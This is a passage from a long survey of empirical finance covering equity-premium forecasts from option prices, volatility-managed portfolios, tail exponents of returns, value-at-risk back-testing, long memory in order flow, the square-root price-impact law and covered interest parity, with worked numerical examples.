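where γ is relative risk aversion. Someone with a γ of 1 puts everything in stocks when the premium equals the variance. If the premium were lower, they would sell some. Most economists think γ is at least 1, so for investors to be willing to hold the whole market, the premium must be at least as large as the variance.

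Martin derived an exact version that uses the variance implied by option prices:

expected market return − risk-free rate ≥ implied variance / (1 + risk-free rate)

An implied volatility of 20 percent a year means a variance of 0.04, which implies a premium of at least about 4 percent. At 45 percent volatility, this lower bound is about 20 percent. Martin found that the bound averaged about 5 percent and rose above 20 percent during the 2008 crisis. Since 5 percent is close to common estimates of the average premium, he suggested using the bound itself as the forecast.

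If that is right, the premium varies far more than dividend ratios suggest, and much of the reward for buying in a crisis comes within months. The evidence so far is inconclusive. In Welch and colleagues' tests, Martin's measure had an R-squared of 5.7 percent in sample and −2.9 percent out of sample. Part of the poor out-of-sample result may be estimation error, because their regressions estimated a slope that Martin's formula sets in advance. Suitable option prices go back only to the 1990s, and a few crises dominate the results.

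Option prices also contain a reward for bearing risk, called the variance risk premium. It is the gap between implied variance and the realised variance that people expect to follow, and it is usually positive. Suppose implied volatility is 20 percent and realised volatility is 16 percent. Someone who sold a contract on the variance, which is volatility squared, collects 0.04 and pays out 0.0256, a profit of 0.0144. If realised volatility is 40 percent instead, the seller pays out 0.16 and loses 0.12, more than the profit from eight periods like the first. A forecaster can expect the seller to profit in most months, but the average over a few calm years is a poor guide to the long-run reward. XIV, an exchange-traded note that gained when VIX futures fell, rose for several years and then lost almost all its value in February 2018.

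In 2009 Bollerslev, Tauchen and Zhou reported that a large gap between implied and recent realised variance was followed by high stock returns, especially over the next quarter. This seems reasonable, because investors who pay a lot for protection probably also demand a lot for holding shares. But in Welch and colleagues' longer sample, the slope fell from 1.03 in the first half to −0.08 in the second, and the out-of-sample R-squared was −8.9 percent. This may be partly because recent realised variance can exceed implied variance in a crash, so the gap predicts a low premium just when Martin's measure predicts a very high one.

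### Does the reward rise with volatility?

If the premium rose in step with variance, an investor who could forecast volatility could also forecast the premium. An example shows how to test whether it does. Suppose calm and turbulent years are equally common, volatility is 10 percent in calm years and 20 percent in turbulent ones, and the premium averages 6 percent. A volatility-managed investor sizes positions in inverse proportion to variance, holding a full position in calm years and a quarter of one in turbulent years.

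| How the premium behaves | Calm / turbulent premium | Sharpe ratio, constant position | Sharpe ratio, managed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 6% / 6% | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Proportional to volatility | 4% / 8% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Proportional to variance | 2.4% / 9.6% | 0.38 | 0.30 |

Managing the position improves the Sharpe ratio only if the premium rises less than volatility does.

In 2017, Alan Moreira and Tyler Muir used historical data to test a portfolio that scales each month's position by the inverse of the previous month's realised variance. For the American market, this portfolio had an alpha of about 4.9 percent a year, and the method also worked for several other well-known strategies. They concluded that the risk premium does not rise enough to compensate for higher volatility. This is hard to reconcile with theories in which investors demand the most reward in bad times, because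 the portfolio does well despite holding less in bad times.

Scott Cederburg and colleagues replied in 2020 with tests on 103 stock strategies. The managed versions beat the originals only about half the time in direct comparisons. They tended to have positive alphas, but to profit from these an investor has to combine the managed and original versions in the right proportions, which are known only afterwards. When Cederburg and colleagues estimated the proportions from past data, the combinations generally did worse than the original strategies, mainly because the best proportions kept changing.

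One of Guo and colleagues' comparisons supports the same conclusion, but only indirectly, because it used the volatility of the 15 predictors instead of the market's own. A rule that held more of the market when the predictors were less volatile had a significant alpha from 1931 to 1974, with a t-statistic of 2.3, but the t-statistic was only 0.2 from 1975 to 2020.

Moreira and Muir's results are consistent with a premium that jumps in crises. Realised volatility often falls back within weeks, while the premium may rise less at first but stay high for longer. In that case, an investor who sells after a volatile month and buys back once volatility falls would avoid some of the worst risk and still earn much of the later reward. There have been too few crises to measure the timing precisely.

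### Payment for risk or a mistake

Even a reliable forecast of the premium would not explain why the premium exists. Suppose an asset will pay 120 in a boom and 80 in a slump, both equally likely, and sells for 95. Ignoring interest, its average return is 5.3 percent. Investors may know the odds but value money more in a slump, when many of them have lost income, and so give the slump a weight of 62.5 percent in setting the price. Or they may not mind risk and wrongly believe the chance of a slump is 62.5 percent. Both cases give the same price and the same average return.

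If the price falls to 90 during a recession, the average return rises to 11 percent. Investors may have become more afraid of losses or more mistaken about the odds, and in both cases a low price predicts a high return. More data on prices and returns alone can't distinguish these explanations, because for any pattern of mistakes there is a pattern of attitudes to risk that would produce the same prices.

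In 2014 Robin Greenwood and Andrei Shleifer compared several surveys of American investors and found that people expected high returns after prices had risen, which is when forecasts based on valuations are low. This favours the view that valuations forecast returns because investors make mistakes, rather than because the payment for bearing risk changes. However, the people who answer surveys may not be the ones whose trades set prices, and someone who says the outlook is bad may be reporting fear as well as a forecast. Whether the cause is mistakes or risk matters to anyone relying on a premium forecast, because competition removes mistakes more readily than payments for risk.

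## How much can be said about extreme returns?

The long-run reward for selling insurance against volatility depends on how often extreme returns occur. Researchers can estimate that frequency fairly well for moves that have happened dozens of times, but they have to extrapolate for moves that have happened once or never, and their estimates can easily differ by a factor of five or more.

### A five-standard-deviation day

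If daily returns followed a normal distribution, very large moves would almost never happen. *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) calculates that a loss of at least five standard deviations would occur on one trading day in about 3.5 million, or once in 13,932 years. A gain or loss of that size would occur about once in 7,000 years.

*Estimating the tail index of Pareto-type distributions from geometric records* (2026) examines the daily returns of the Dow Jones index from 1985 to 2025, measured in standard deviations calculated over the whole period. A line fitted to the larger moves implies that the index rises or falls by five standard deviations or more on 0.2 to 0.3 percent of days, or about once every one to two years on average. Because volatility clusters, a crisis can bring several such days in a month, and then years may pass without another such day.

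### The tail exponent

The tails of a distribution are its two ends, where the extreme returns are. In many markets a power law describes them well:

probability of a move larger than x ≈ C / x^α

Here C sets the overall frequency of large moves. The tail exponent α measures how quickly moves become rarer as their size grows, so a lower α means more extreme moves. With an α of 3, moves twice as large are 2³ = 8 times rarer, and moves ten times as large are 1,000 times rarer.

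The table compares Dowd and colleagues' figures for the normal distribution with those for a power law with an exponent of 3. The power-law figures are based on an assumed rate of one fall of five standard deviations every 800 trading days, roughly half the Dow's rate for rises and falls of that size combined.

| Fall of at least | Normal distribution: once in | Power law: once in |
|---|---|---|
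| 3 standard deviations | 3 years | 8 months |
| 4 | 126 years | 1.6 years |
| 5 | 13,932 years | 3.2 years |
| 6 | 4 million years | 5.5 years |
| 10 | 5 × 10²⁰ years | 26 years |

The exponent also determines which averages exist. The variance of returns is finite only if α is above 2, and the variance of squared returns only if α is above 4. With an exponent near 3, an asset has a well-defined volatility, but the variance of its squared returns is infinite, so a single day can dominate their average even over decades. This helps explain why a few extreme days can change the ranking of volatility models.

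A common way to estimate the exponent, Hill's method, uses only the k returns beyond some cutoff:

α ≈ k / (sum of ln(return / cutoff) over those k returns)

Suppose the cutoff is 2 percent and five returns exceed it, at 2.2, 2.5, 3, 4 and 6 percent. The estimated power-law exponent is 2.0, but without the largest return it would be 2.8. Lowering the cutoff makes the estimate more stable by adding data, but it also brings in ordinary returns that may not follow the power law.

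### Is there an inverse cubic law?

In 1963 the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot proposed, from a study of cotton prices, that returns have an exponent below 2 and therefore an infinite variance. If he had been right, volatility as this field defines it would not exist. *Inverse Cubic Law for the Distribution of Stock Price Variations* (Gopikrishnan, Meyer and colleagues, 1998) tested this with far more data, using a record of every trade in the three major US stock markets during 1994 and 1995. It calculated about 40 million five-minute returns for the 1,000 largest companies and divided each one by the standard deviation of that company's returns.

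The exponent was 3.1 for gains and 2.84 for losses, and the power law fitted moves from 2 to 100 standard deviations. For one-minute returns on the S&P 500 over 13 years, the corresponding exponents were 2.93 and 3.02. These values are well above Mandelbrot's range, and the pattern is called the inverse cubic law because the exponents are close to 3.

The estimates are less precise than you would expect from 40 million observations. Gopikrishnan and colleagues reported an error of only 0.03 for the exponent of gains, but their second method, which extrapolated from moves beyond five standard deviations, gave 2.84 instead of 3.1. Large moves cluster in time and many shares jump together, so the data contain far fewer independent extremes than large moves. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* cites earlier research that reached the same conclusion about dependent returns. It also cites a study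 that found no statistically significant difference between the tails for gains and losses.

Other markets have produced a wider range of exponents. Mu and Zhou (2010), in *Nonuniversal distributions of stock returns in an emerging market*, studied one-minute returns on all Chinese A-shares from January 2004 to June 2006. The exponents of individual shares varied around 3, from about 2 to 5. Shares in smaller companies and shares with higher turnover had heavier tails, but company size and turnover together explained only 11 to 13 percent of the variation between shares.

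The exponent also depends on the interval over which returns are measured. If returns have a finite variance, the sum of many of them should approach a normal distribution, although volatility clustering slows this down. *Financial Return Distributions* (Watorek, Kwapień and Drożdż, 2021) reports that, in data from 2017 to 2020, the average exponent for major currencies rose from 3.2 for one-second returns to about 5 for hourly ones. For large American shares, it rose from 3.7 to 5.0. The share figures come from contracts that track share prices, which may behave slightly differently from the shares themselves.

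Research on data from the 1990s and earlier had found exponents near 3 for US share returns over periods as long as 16 days. One explanation for the change is that trading has sped up, so an hour now contains as much activity as a day once did. But Watorek and colleagues found no sign in their data that this trend had continued, and hourly returns on the S&P 500 still had an exponent of about 3.

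Watorek and colleagues conclude that the inverse cubic pattern is too variable to be called "a law", but common enough to be a useful reference. *Mandelbrot, Financial Markets and the Origins of "Econophysics"* (2026) is a little more favourable to universality, describing heavy tails with similar exponents across asset classes, but it warns of cutoffs and changes of regime. An exponent of 3 is a sensible first guess for returns over a few minutes in a large market, but assessing the risk of a particular asset over a particular period requires a separate estimate.

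Some researchers would replace the power law with a curve that also covers ordinary returns, such as the q-Gaussian, a bell-shaped curve with adjustable tails. Boor, da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Power-Law Advantage in the Tails Outweigh the Global q-Gaussian Description?*, compared the two on American and Brazilian shares and cryptocurrencies, with data up to 2025. The power law generally fitted the most extreme returns better, but they preferred the q-Gaussian because it described the whole distribution at every interval they studied. A heavy-tailed q-Gaussian approaches a power law far from the centre, so the choice matters less for extreme returns.

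### Do large funds cause the extremes?

In 2003, Xavier Gabaix and colleagues proposed an explanation that predicts an exponent of exactly 3. Very large investors make very large trades, and the number of trades above a given volume V falls in proportion to 1/V^1.5. A trade moves the price in proportion to the square root of its volume. A trade must therefore be four times as large to move the price twice as far, and such trades are 4^1.5 = 8 times rarer.

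Farmer and Lillo, in *On the origin of power law tails in price fluctuations*, disputed both steps. In London, they found that price moves grew with roughly the 0.26 power of order size, well below the square root. In New York, price moves grew even more slowly for the largest orders. With a power of 0.25, the theory would give a return exponent of 1.5 / 0.25 = 6, which is far too high. Trading volumes in London's electronic market also showed no clear power law. Vodafone and Shell shares had nearly identical volume distributions, but their return exponents were about 4.3 and 2.2.

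They also showed that the statistical test behind the original theory was weak. When they used real orders for Vodafone shares to simulate price moves that grew with the 0.3 power of volume, the test still accepted a square-root relationship.

Gabaix's group replied in *On the Origin of Power-Law Fluctuations in Stock Prices* that investors split large orders into many small trades, so measuring trades one at a time understates the effect of the whole order. This is a strong reply on the second step, and *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024) supports the square-root rule for split orders. The reply gives less support to the claim about large investors. *An empirical study of the tails of mutual fund size* (2010) found that fund sizes are much closer to a log-normal distribution than to a power law, which would include more very large funds, and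 concluded that fund sizes cannot explain the power law in trading volume.

A rival explanation is that large moves come from gaps in the available offers. If someone offers 100 shares at 50.00 and the next offer is at 51.00, an order for 100 shares can raise the lowest asking price by 2 percent. *What really causes large price changes?* found very little difference between the effects of large and small orders, and attributed large moves to such gaps. Hashimoto lists herding and random growth processes as other possible explanations, and notes that nobody had measured their relative importance. His simulations are a start, but the cause of the exponent remains unsettled.

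### Tails over decades and tails tomorrow

Heavy tails can result simply from mixing calm and turbulent days. Suppose returns are normally distributed every day, with a volatility of 0.5 percent on 80 percent of days and 2 percent on the rest. The overall standard deviation is then 1 percent. Moves of 5 percent or more occur on about 0.25 percent of days, roughly as often as five-standard-deviation moves in the Dow. Nearly all of them happen on turbulent days, when a 5 percent move is only 2.5 standard deviations.

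This simple mixture fails for larger moves. It produces a 10 percent move about once in 35,000 years, while a power law with an exponent of 3 and the same number of 5 percent moves produces one every 13 years. A wider range of volatilities would narrow the gap, but Ratliff-Crain and colleagues found that some excess of extreme returns remained in Dow shares after adjusting for volatility.

*International Financial Markets Through 150 Years* (2025) finds that the long-run tail of returns is heavier than that of a normal distribution. The long-run tail is useful for deciding how much capital a pension fund needs over several decades. A trader worried about tomorrow needs the conditional tail, which is the distribution of extreme returns given today's volatility. If the forecast volatility for tomorrow is 0.5 percent, a 5 percent fall is very unlikely, however often such falls happen over the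 long run.

In a portfolio, the correlations between assets also change. *Multivariate Distributions in Non–Stationary Complex Systems II* (Heckens, Manolakis and colleagues, 2024) studied combinations of 479 American shares in 2014. The tails were heavier over periods of 25 or 50 trading days than within single days, because the correlations shifted from one day to the next. A risk model that updates each share's volatility but keeps the correlations fixed can therefore underestimate large losses.

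### Value-at-risk and back-testing

Banks and funds often summarise their risk as value-at-risk, or VaR, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a stated share of days. If returns are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a volatility of 1 percent, the 5 percent VaR is a loss of 1.64 percent and the 1 percent VaR is a loss of 2.33 percent.

Filtered historical simulation doesn't assume a normal distribution. The forecaster divides each past return by the volatility forecast for that day, finds the value that only 5 percent of the results fall below, and multiplies it by tomorrow's volatility forecast. If that value is −1.7 and tomorrow's forecast is 2 percent, the VaR is a loss of 3.4 percent. The method keeps any heavy tails that remain after adjusting for volatility, but it can't generate a shock larger, relative to forecast volatility, than the worst one in the data.

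To back-test these forecasts, researchers count breaches, the days on which the loss exceeded the VaR. Over 847 days, a correct 5 percent VaR should have about 42 breaches, though the number will usually fall between 30 and 55 by chance. Kupiec's test checks whether the number is too far from the expected one. Christoffersen's test checks whether a breach is more likely just after another breach. A VaR that never changes could have the right number of breaches over three years, but with most of them in a few turbulent months, when the warning matters most.

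Christensen and colleagues ran both tests on 29 Dow Jones shares, using filtered historical simulation with the volatility models they had compared. Every model in the table except the basic HAR used the nine extra predictors from that comparison.

| Model | Days with a breach (target 5%) | Shares failing Kupiec's test | Shares failing Christoffersen's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic HAR | 5.3% | 5 of 29 | 4 of 29 |
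| HAR with extra predictors | 16.0% | 29 of 29 | 5 of 29 |
| HAR on logarithms | 4.7% | 4 of 29 | 0 of 29 |
| Random forest | 6.6% | 14 of 29 | 2 of 29 |
| Preferred neural network | 5.7% | 8 of 29 | 3 of 29 |

The HAR model with extra predictors had a slightly lower average squared error than the basic one, but three times as many breaches. If returns were normally distributed, its 16 percent breach rate would mean its VaR was about 40 percent too small. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a model is safe for managing risk. The basic HAR's good result also needs some caution, because the test period included neither February 2018 nor the pandemic.

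Counting breaches does not measure how large the losses are. Two portfolios can both lose more than 2 percent on 5 percent of days, while one typically loses 3 percent on those days and the other sometimes loses 30 percent.

### Twenty-five standard deviations, several days in a row

By August 2007, one of Goldman Sachs's largest hedge funds had lost 27 percent that year. The bank's chief financial officer, David Viniar, said it had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Dowd and colleagues calculated that under a normal distribution such a move would happen about once in 10¹³⁵ years, far less often than the once in 100,000 years that commentators had suggested. They concluded that even one such event makes bad luck an implausible explanation.

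Heavy tails alone do not explain it either. Under the power law in the first table, a fall of 25 standard deviations would happen about once in 400 years, and several in a row would still be extraordinary unless volatility had risen. The model's standard deviation was almost certainly far too small for that month's conditions, and it seems to have adjusted very slowly. In a GARCH model with Engle's typical weights, one move of 25 standard deviations raises the next day's expected volatility about sevenfold, so a second move of the same size would be only 3.5 standard deviations.

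The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo later argued that the trouble began when one or more large funds quickly sold their positions. Other funds held similar shares and sold too as their losses grew. A standard deviation estimated from earlier returns could not show this danger, because the funds had not all tried to sell at once during that period.

In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Nassim Taleb recalls two partners of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998, offering a similar excuse: they described its losses as a "10 sigma" (ten standard deviation) event. He puts the chance of such an event below 1 in 10²³ under a normal distribution and at 1 in 203 under a power law with an exponent of 2. Even someone who had been 99.9999999 percent sure of the normal distribution should have abandoned it after seeing such a loss.

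### What remains out of reach

Nobody can use a tail exponent to predict the date of a crash. If crashes happen independently and once in 20 years on average, the next 20 years have a 37 percent chance of no crash and a 26 percent chance of at least two. A volatility forecast can show that the danger is higher than usual, but it doesn't give a date either.

The frequency of events rarer than those on record is also very uncertain. *Estimating the tail index of Pareto-type distributions from geometric records* estimates the Dow's tail from nine record-setting moves and the others that came close to those records. One of its estimates of the power-law exponent is 3.1, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.4 to 3.8. On 19 October 1987 the Dow fell 22.6 percent, or about 20 standard deviations. If falls of five standard deviations happen once in 800 days, the ends of that interval imply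 a fall this large once in 90 years or once in 620 years. Both figures assume that the same power law applies to moves of that size and will continue to apply. US exchanges now stop trading for the day if the S&P 500 falls 20 percent, so even a perfect estimate from earlier data could be wrong about future falls.

A few weeks of data can change the answer even more. Watorek and colleagues calculated the exponent of hourly returns from 2018 to 2020 for an index of 30 French shares. It was 2.7 with all the data and 6.2 without the three weeks from 9 to 27 March 2020, when the pandemic hit markets. An exponent of 2.7 would make moves twice as large about 6 times rarer, while 6.2 would make them over 70 times rarer. Someone making the estimate in February 2020 could not have known how much those three weeks would change it.

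Back-testing can't settle such questions. Suppose a bank estimates the loss that it should exceed on one day in 10,000, but it actually exceeds that loss on one day in 1,000, on average. In a test of 847 days, the bank would still have a 43 percent chance of never exceeding it.

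## Which patterns hold in order flow and across whole markets?

Orders to buy and sell arrive by the million, so researchers can measure patterns in them much more precisely than the frequency of crashes. They can fairly easily predict whether the next order will be a buy or a sell, even though the price stays unpredictable. Other regularities hold across whole markets, either because traders enforce them or because they follow from arithmetic.

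### Predictable orders, unpredictable prices

On most exchanges a trader can post a limit order, an offer to buy or sell at a stated price, and wait for someone to accept it. A trader can also send a market order, which trades at once against the best waiting offer. Market orders to buy tend to push the price up, and market orders to sell tend to push it down. Researchers record each market order as +1 for a buy or −1 for a sell and study the sequence of signs.

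In 2004 Lillo and Farmer, in *The long memory of the efficient market*, examined about 9 million market orders for 20 London shares between 1999 and 2002. The autocorrelation of the signs faded very slowly:

autocorrelation at a lag of k orders ∝ 1 / k^0.6

By this formula, the correlation between orders 1,000 trades apart is 1/63 of the correlation between neighbouring orders. In Vodafone shares, the balance of buying and selling in one five-minute interval was still correlated with the balance ten trading days later. Statisticians say a series has long memory when its autocorrelation fades this slowly, with an exponent below 1.

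Lillo and Farmer predicted each order's sign (buy or sell) from a weighted sum of roughly the previous 50 signs. When the sum was 0.5, the next order was a buy about 75 percent of the time. If every buy raised the price by the same amount, anyone could have profited from this. To see what such a market would look like, they used Vodafone's real orders to calculate an artificial price, in which orders of the same size always had the same effect. The typical price change grows in proportion to time^H, where H is the Hurst exponent, and a random walk has an H of 0.5. H was 0.66 for the artificial price, so its trends persisted, but only 0.53 for the real price changes caused by the same orders.

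The same combination appears in much more recent data. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) found a memory exponent of 0.66 for the orders and an H of 0.49 for the price in Apple shares from December 2024 to August 2025.

Part of the explanation is that the supply of waiting offers adjusts. A market order changes the best available price only if it is at least as large as the amount on offer at that price. Lillo and Farmer found that somewhat more than half of market orders moved the price when it was hard to predict whether the next order would be a buy or a sell. When a buy was very likely, 48 percent of buys moved the price, compared with 61 percent of the unexpected sells. They suggest that someone who wants to sell a large holding takes advantage of a run of buyers by posting larger offers.

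The adjustment removes only about a quarter of the predictable price movement. If the next order has a 75 percent chance of being a buy, it raises the price 36 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.48) and lowers it 15 percent of the time (0.25 × 0.61), a gap of 21 percentage points. If every order had the same chance of moving the price, about 57 percent, the gap would be 28 or 29 points. Lillo and Farmer acknowledge that they have not shown that the adjustment is sufficient. In a rival account from the same year, Jean-Philippe Bouchaud and others argued that much of each order's effect on the price fades over the following hours, as new limit orders arrive.

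### Large orders in small pieces

A fund that wants ten million shares cannot buy them all at once, because too few are on offer and other traders would raise their prices if they knew about the order. The fund therefore splits the order into small pieces and sends them over hours, days or weeks. In *A theory for long-memory in supply and demand*, Lillo, Mike and Farmer showed how this practice could produce long memory.

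Their model has a fixed number of hidden "parent" orders, each of which is a buy or a sell at random. At each step, one parent is chosen at random and sends a "child" order of one unit. When a parent is complete, a new one with a random sign and size replaces it. The number of children per parent, L, follows a power law:

probability that a parent has more than L children ∝ 1 / L^α

Two child orders from the same parent always have the same sign, and orders from different parents are unrelated. The correlation between orders far apart therefore depends on how many orders come from very long parents. With an α of 1.5, parents at least 100 times as long are 1,000 times rarer, but each sends 100 times as many orders. Their share of all orders is therefore only ten times smaller. The autocorrelation fades at the same rate, falling tenfold when the lag grows a hundredfold, which gives the general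 prediction:

memory exponent = α − 1

The model thus links the memory in the signs, which anyone can measure, to the sizes of traders' full orders, which they try to hide. Lillo and colleagues had no data on those sizes, so they used trades that London dealers had arranged privately, which are less likely to have been split. For all 20 shares together, these trades implied a memory exponent of 0.59, close to the measured average of 0.57. But the model failed a stricter test, because shares with a higher predicted exponent did not have a higher measured one. The private trades may have been a poor substitute for the hidden orders.

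A proper test needed records that identify each trader. In *Can we infer microscopic financial information from the long memory*, Sato and Kanazawa (2023) used such records from the Tokyo Stock Exchange for 2012 to 2020. They classified traders as splitters if their runs of buys or sells were too long to be chance. Typically, a quarter of the traders in a share were splitters, and they sent about 80 percent of its market orders. The sizes of their parent orders followed power laws, usually with an α between 1 and 2. This time the predicted exponent matched the measured one across shares as well as on average.

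This is strong support, but long memory is hard to measure even in large samples, and Sato and Kanazawa corrected their estimates for a bias that they had calculated using the same model. The model was less successful at inferring the number of splitters from public data. Its estimates rose and fell with the true number but were too low, probably because real splitters trade at very different speeds.

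### Splitting or herding?

Long runs of buying could also come from many investors copying each other or reacting at different speeds to the same news. Blake LeBaron and Ryuichi Yamamoto built a model in which imitation alone produces very persistent order flow. The correlation between orders should come from pairs sent by the same investor if splitting is the cause, and mostly from pairs sent by different investors if herding is the cause.

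Tóth, Palit and colleagues (2011), in *Why is equity order flow so persistent?*, made this comparison using more than 39 million orders for six London shares, with data identifying the exchange member that placed each order. Pairs of orders from the same member accounted for about 75 percent of the correlation between one order and the next. For orders more than about ten apart, same-member pairs accounted for all of the correlation, because orders from different members were slightly negatively correlated. Under simple herding, the same-member share would have been only about 6 percent.

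Exchange members are often brokers acting for many clients, so some of the apparent splitting could be herding by clients of the same broker. Tóth and colleagues simulated investors who copied each other and tended to choose the same brokers. Even when this tendency was strong, the simulations produced much less apparent splitting than most of the real data. Their conclusion applies only to periods of up to a few hours, and they accept that investors herd over months.

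Cryptocurrency markets seemed to show the opposite, but *Herding or Racing?* (Bai, 2026) shows that this mostly reflects the number of wallets. On Uniswap, an exchange that runs as a program on a blockchain, every trade carries the address of the wallet that sent it. Earlier researchers had found that most of the correlation came from pairs of trades by different wallets, and they linked this to herding. In Bai's data for one week of 2024, the correlation between consecutive trades was 0.81 when they came from the same wallet and only 0.037 when they came from different wallets, but 97.5 percent of consecutive pairs came from different wallets. Multiplying each correlation by its share of pairs gives 0.036 for different wallets and 0.020 for the same wallet, so different wallets supply nearly two-thirds of the total despite their much weaker correlation.

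Bai therefore recommends also reporting the ratio of the two correlations, which was about 0.05 in that week. On another blockchain exchange, where traders post limit orders, the ratio was around 0.75, so different accounts did tend to trade in the same direction. They were probably not copying each other, because the agreement was just as strong among orders in the same block, a batch of transactions processed together, whose senders could not have seen each other's trades. A model using only recent prices and trading on Binance, a much larger exchange, accounted for 73 to 84 percent of the agreement between accounts. Traders had seen the price change on Binance and were racing to accept out-of-date offers. This evidence covers one contract over 188 hours.

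### The square-root rule

Splitting an order reduces its effect on the price but does not remove it. The average effect follows a simple formula, the square-root rule:

price impact ≈ Y × σ × √(Q / V)

Here Q is the size of the whole parent order, V is the volume that the market trades in a day, σ is the daily volatility, and Y is a constant close to 1. If a fund buys 1 percent of a day's volume in a share with a volatility of 2 percent, and Y is 1, the price rises by

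2% × √0.01 = 0.2%

An order four times as large raises the price by 0.4 percent, only twice as much. The price follows roughly the same curve while the order executes, so the fund pays on average about two-thirds of the final increase, or 0.13 percent in the smaller case.

How fast an order is executed makes little difference to how far it moves the price. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth, 2026) compares two orders of the same size, one executed at 0.1 percent of market volume and the other ten times as fast. A standard class of models predicts that the fast order will move the price about 3.2 times as far, but in real data the two have nearly the same impact.

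The rule describes an average, so nobody could see it in a single order. A share with a daily volatility of 2 percent typically moves ten times as far for other reasons as it does because of the fund's purchase. If each order took a day, researchers would need about 10,000 orders to measure an average impact of 0.2 percent to within 0.02 percentage points.

The Tokyo records are large enough for this. In *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (2024), Sato and Kanazawa measured the exponent separately for every liquid share on the exchange between 2012 and 2019. They split the period in two and counted a share that appeared in both parts twice, giving 2,299 samples.

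| | Number measured | Average exponent | Spread (standard deviation) | Spread expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 2,299 | 0.489 | 0.071 | 0.062 |
| Individual traders | 1,293 | 0.493 | 0.177 | 0.167 |

The last column comes from simulations in which the true exponent was exactly 0.5 for every share and trader. The method slightly underestimates the exponent, so the simulated shares also averaged 0.489, and correcting for this gives 0.500. Chance alone would therefore produce nearly all the variation between shares and between traders. The constant Y did vary, averaging 0.84 across shares. At that average, the fund's impact would be 0.17 percent instead of 0.2 percent.

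The survey also counts against the theory that large funds cause extreme returns. If that theory were right, the impact exponent would differ between shares depending on how their order sizes are distributed, but Sato and Kanazawa found no such relationship. Their result is very precise but covers only one exchange. Vasaikar estimated an exponent of 0.50 for Apple, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.66, but had to guess from anonymous records which trades belonged together.

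### Why a square root?

One explanation is that few traders are willing to sell very close to the current price, and more are willing as the price rises. If the amount on offer grows in proportion to the distance from the current price, the total a buyer must purchase to move the price by x grows with x². The price change therefore grows with the square root of the order's size. This explanation requires no assumption about what the buyer knows. Many economists instead think that prices respond to large orders because the traders placing them may have information that others lack.

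In *The "double" square-root law*, Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025) tested this by shuffling the identities of traders in the Tokyo data. The resulting artificial parent orders, made up of trades by unrelated people, had the same square-root impact as real ones. This is hard to explain if the market responds to what a particular trader knows. But the simple account of waiting offers also predicts that impact will be proportional to size for small orders, and the square root appears at volumes about 300 times smaller than this account predicts.

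Bonart (2026), in *Diffusive in plain sight*, derives the rule from competition. Arbitrageurs remove any predictable pattern that a regular trader's orders leave in prices, so the price changes that the trader causes must be uncorrelated with each other. The typical size of their sum therefore grows with the square root of the number of trades. Bouchaud and colleagues object that the rule describes the average impact in the direction of the order, whereas this argument gives only the typical size of a fluctuation. The argument also requires the market to recognise each trader's orders among anonymous ones. They say that if Bonart is right, orders separated by long gaps should break the rule. Their firm's trading data don't seem to show this, but they plan to look again.

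Sato, Fujiwara and Kanazawa (2025), in *Why financial prices exhibit Brownian motion despite predictable order flow*, instead take the square-root rule as given and use it to explain why predictable orders produce an unpredictable price. Suppose parent orders have an α of 1.5, so their sizes have a finite average but infinite variance. If impact were proportional to size, its variance would be infinite too, and the largest orders would create long, predictable trends. Under the square-root rule, squared impact is proportional to order size, so its average is finite. The price is then the sum of many independent moves with finite variance, and over long periods it behaves like a random walk.

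This accounts for more of the puzzle than the adjustment of offers that Lillo and Farmer measured. In the model, the signs of orders have long memory, but the correlation of price changes fades much faster, as 1/k^1.5 in this example. But some short-term predictability remains, and the model does not explain where the square root comes from. Bonart's argument cannot simply fill that gap, because it assumes the unpredictability of prices that Sato and colleagues want to explain.

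### Prices that arbitrage ties together

Competition also creates regularities between prices, and one of the most reliable used to be covered interest parity. It links the exchange rate for an immediate trade, called the spot rate, with the forward rate, which two parties agree now for an exchange at a later date:

forward rate = spot rate × (1 + dollar interest rate) / (1 + euro interest rate)

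If the spot rate is 1.10 dollars per euro and one-year interest rates are 5 percent in dollars and 3 percent in euros, the one-year forward rate should be 1.1214 dollars per euro. If it is 1.13 instead, a bank can borrow 1.10 dollars, exchange them for one euro, lend the euro at 3 percent and agree now to sell the resulting 1.03 euros at 1.13. In a year it will receive 1.164 dollars and owe 1.155. The profit doesn't depend on what happens to the euro, so banks would repeat the trade until their forward sales of euros pushed the forward rate down. As long as somebody can do this trade cheaply, parity predicts the gap between the spot and forward rates very accurately, even though it doesn't predict whether the euro will rise or fall.

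Before 2008 the relation usually held to within a few hundredths of a percentage point for major currencies. It broke down in the financial crisis, when banks were short of dollars and afraid to lend to each other, and did not fully recover afterwards. Wenxin Du, Alexander Tepper and Adrien Verdelhan reported in 2018 that the gap for major currencies against the dollar had averaged about a quarter of a percentage point a year between 2010 and 2016. In the example, a gap of that size would put the forward rate at about 1.124.

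The main reason they give is that new regulations made the trade more expensive for banks by requiring them to hold capital against their total assets, including nearly riskless ones. If a bank must fund 3 percent of a position with its own capital, and its shareholders expect a 10 percent return on that capital, the trade must earn at least 0.3 percentage points a year to be worthwhile. The timing supports this explanation, because gaps widened for short contracts that ran past the end of a quarter, when many banks report their balance sheets and want them to look small. Traders could predict this widening but could not cheaply remove it. Demand mattered too, because investors in Europe and Japan wanted to hold dollar assets without the currency risk, and someone had to take the other side of their hedges.

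### The arithmetic of active management

Some regularities don't depend on anyone enforcing them. In 1991 William Sharpe compared passive investors, who hold every share in proportion to its market value, with active investors, who hold anything else. Suppose the whole market returns 8 percent in a year. Passive investors earn 8 percent before costs. Since the two groups together own the whole market, active investors must also average 8 percent before costs, weighted by the money they manage. One active investor can beat the market only if another falls behind. Active investors pay more for research and trading, so as a group they earn less than passive investors after costs.

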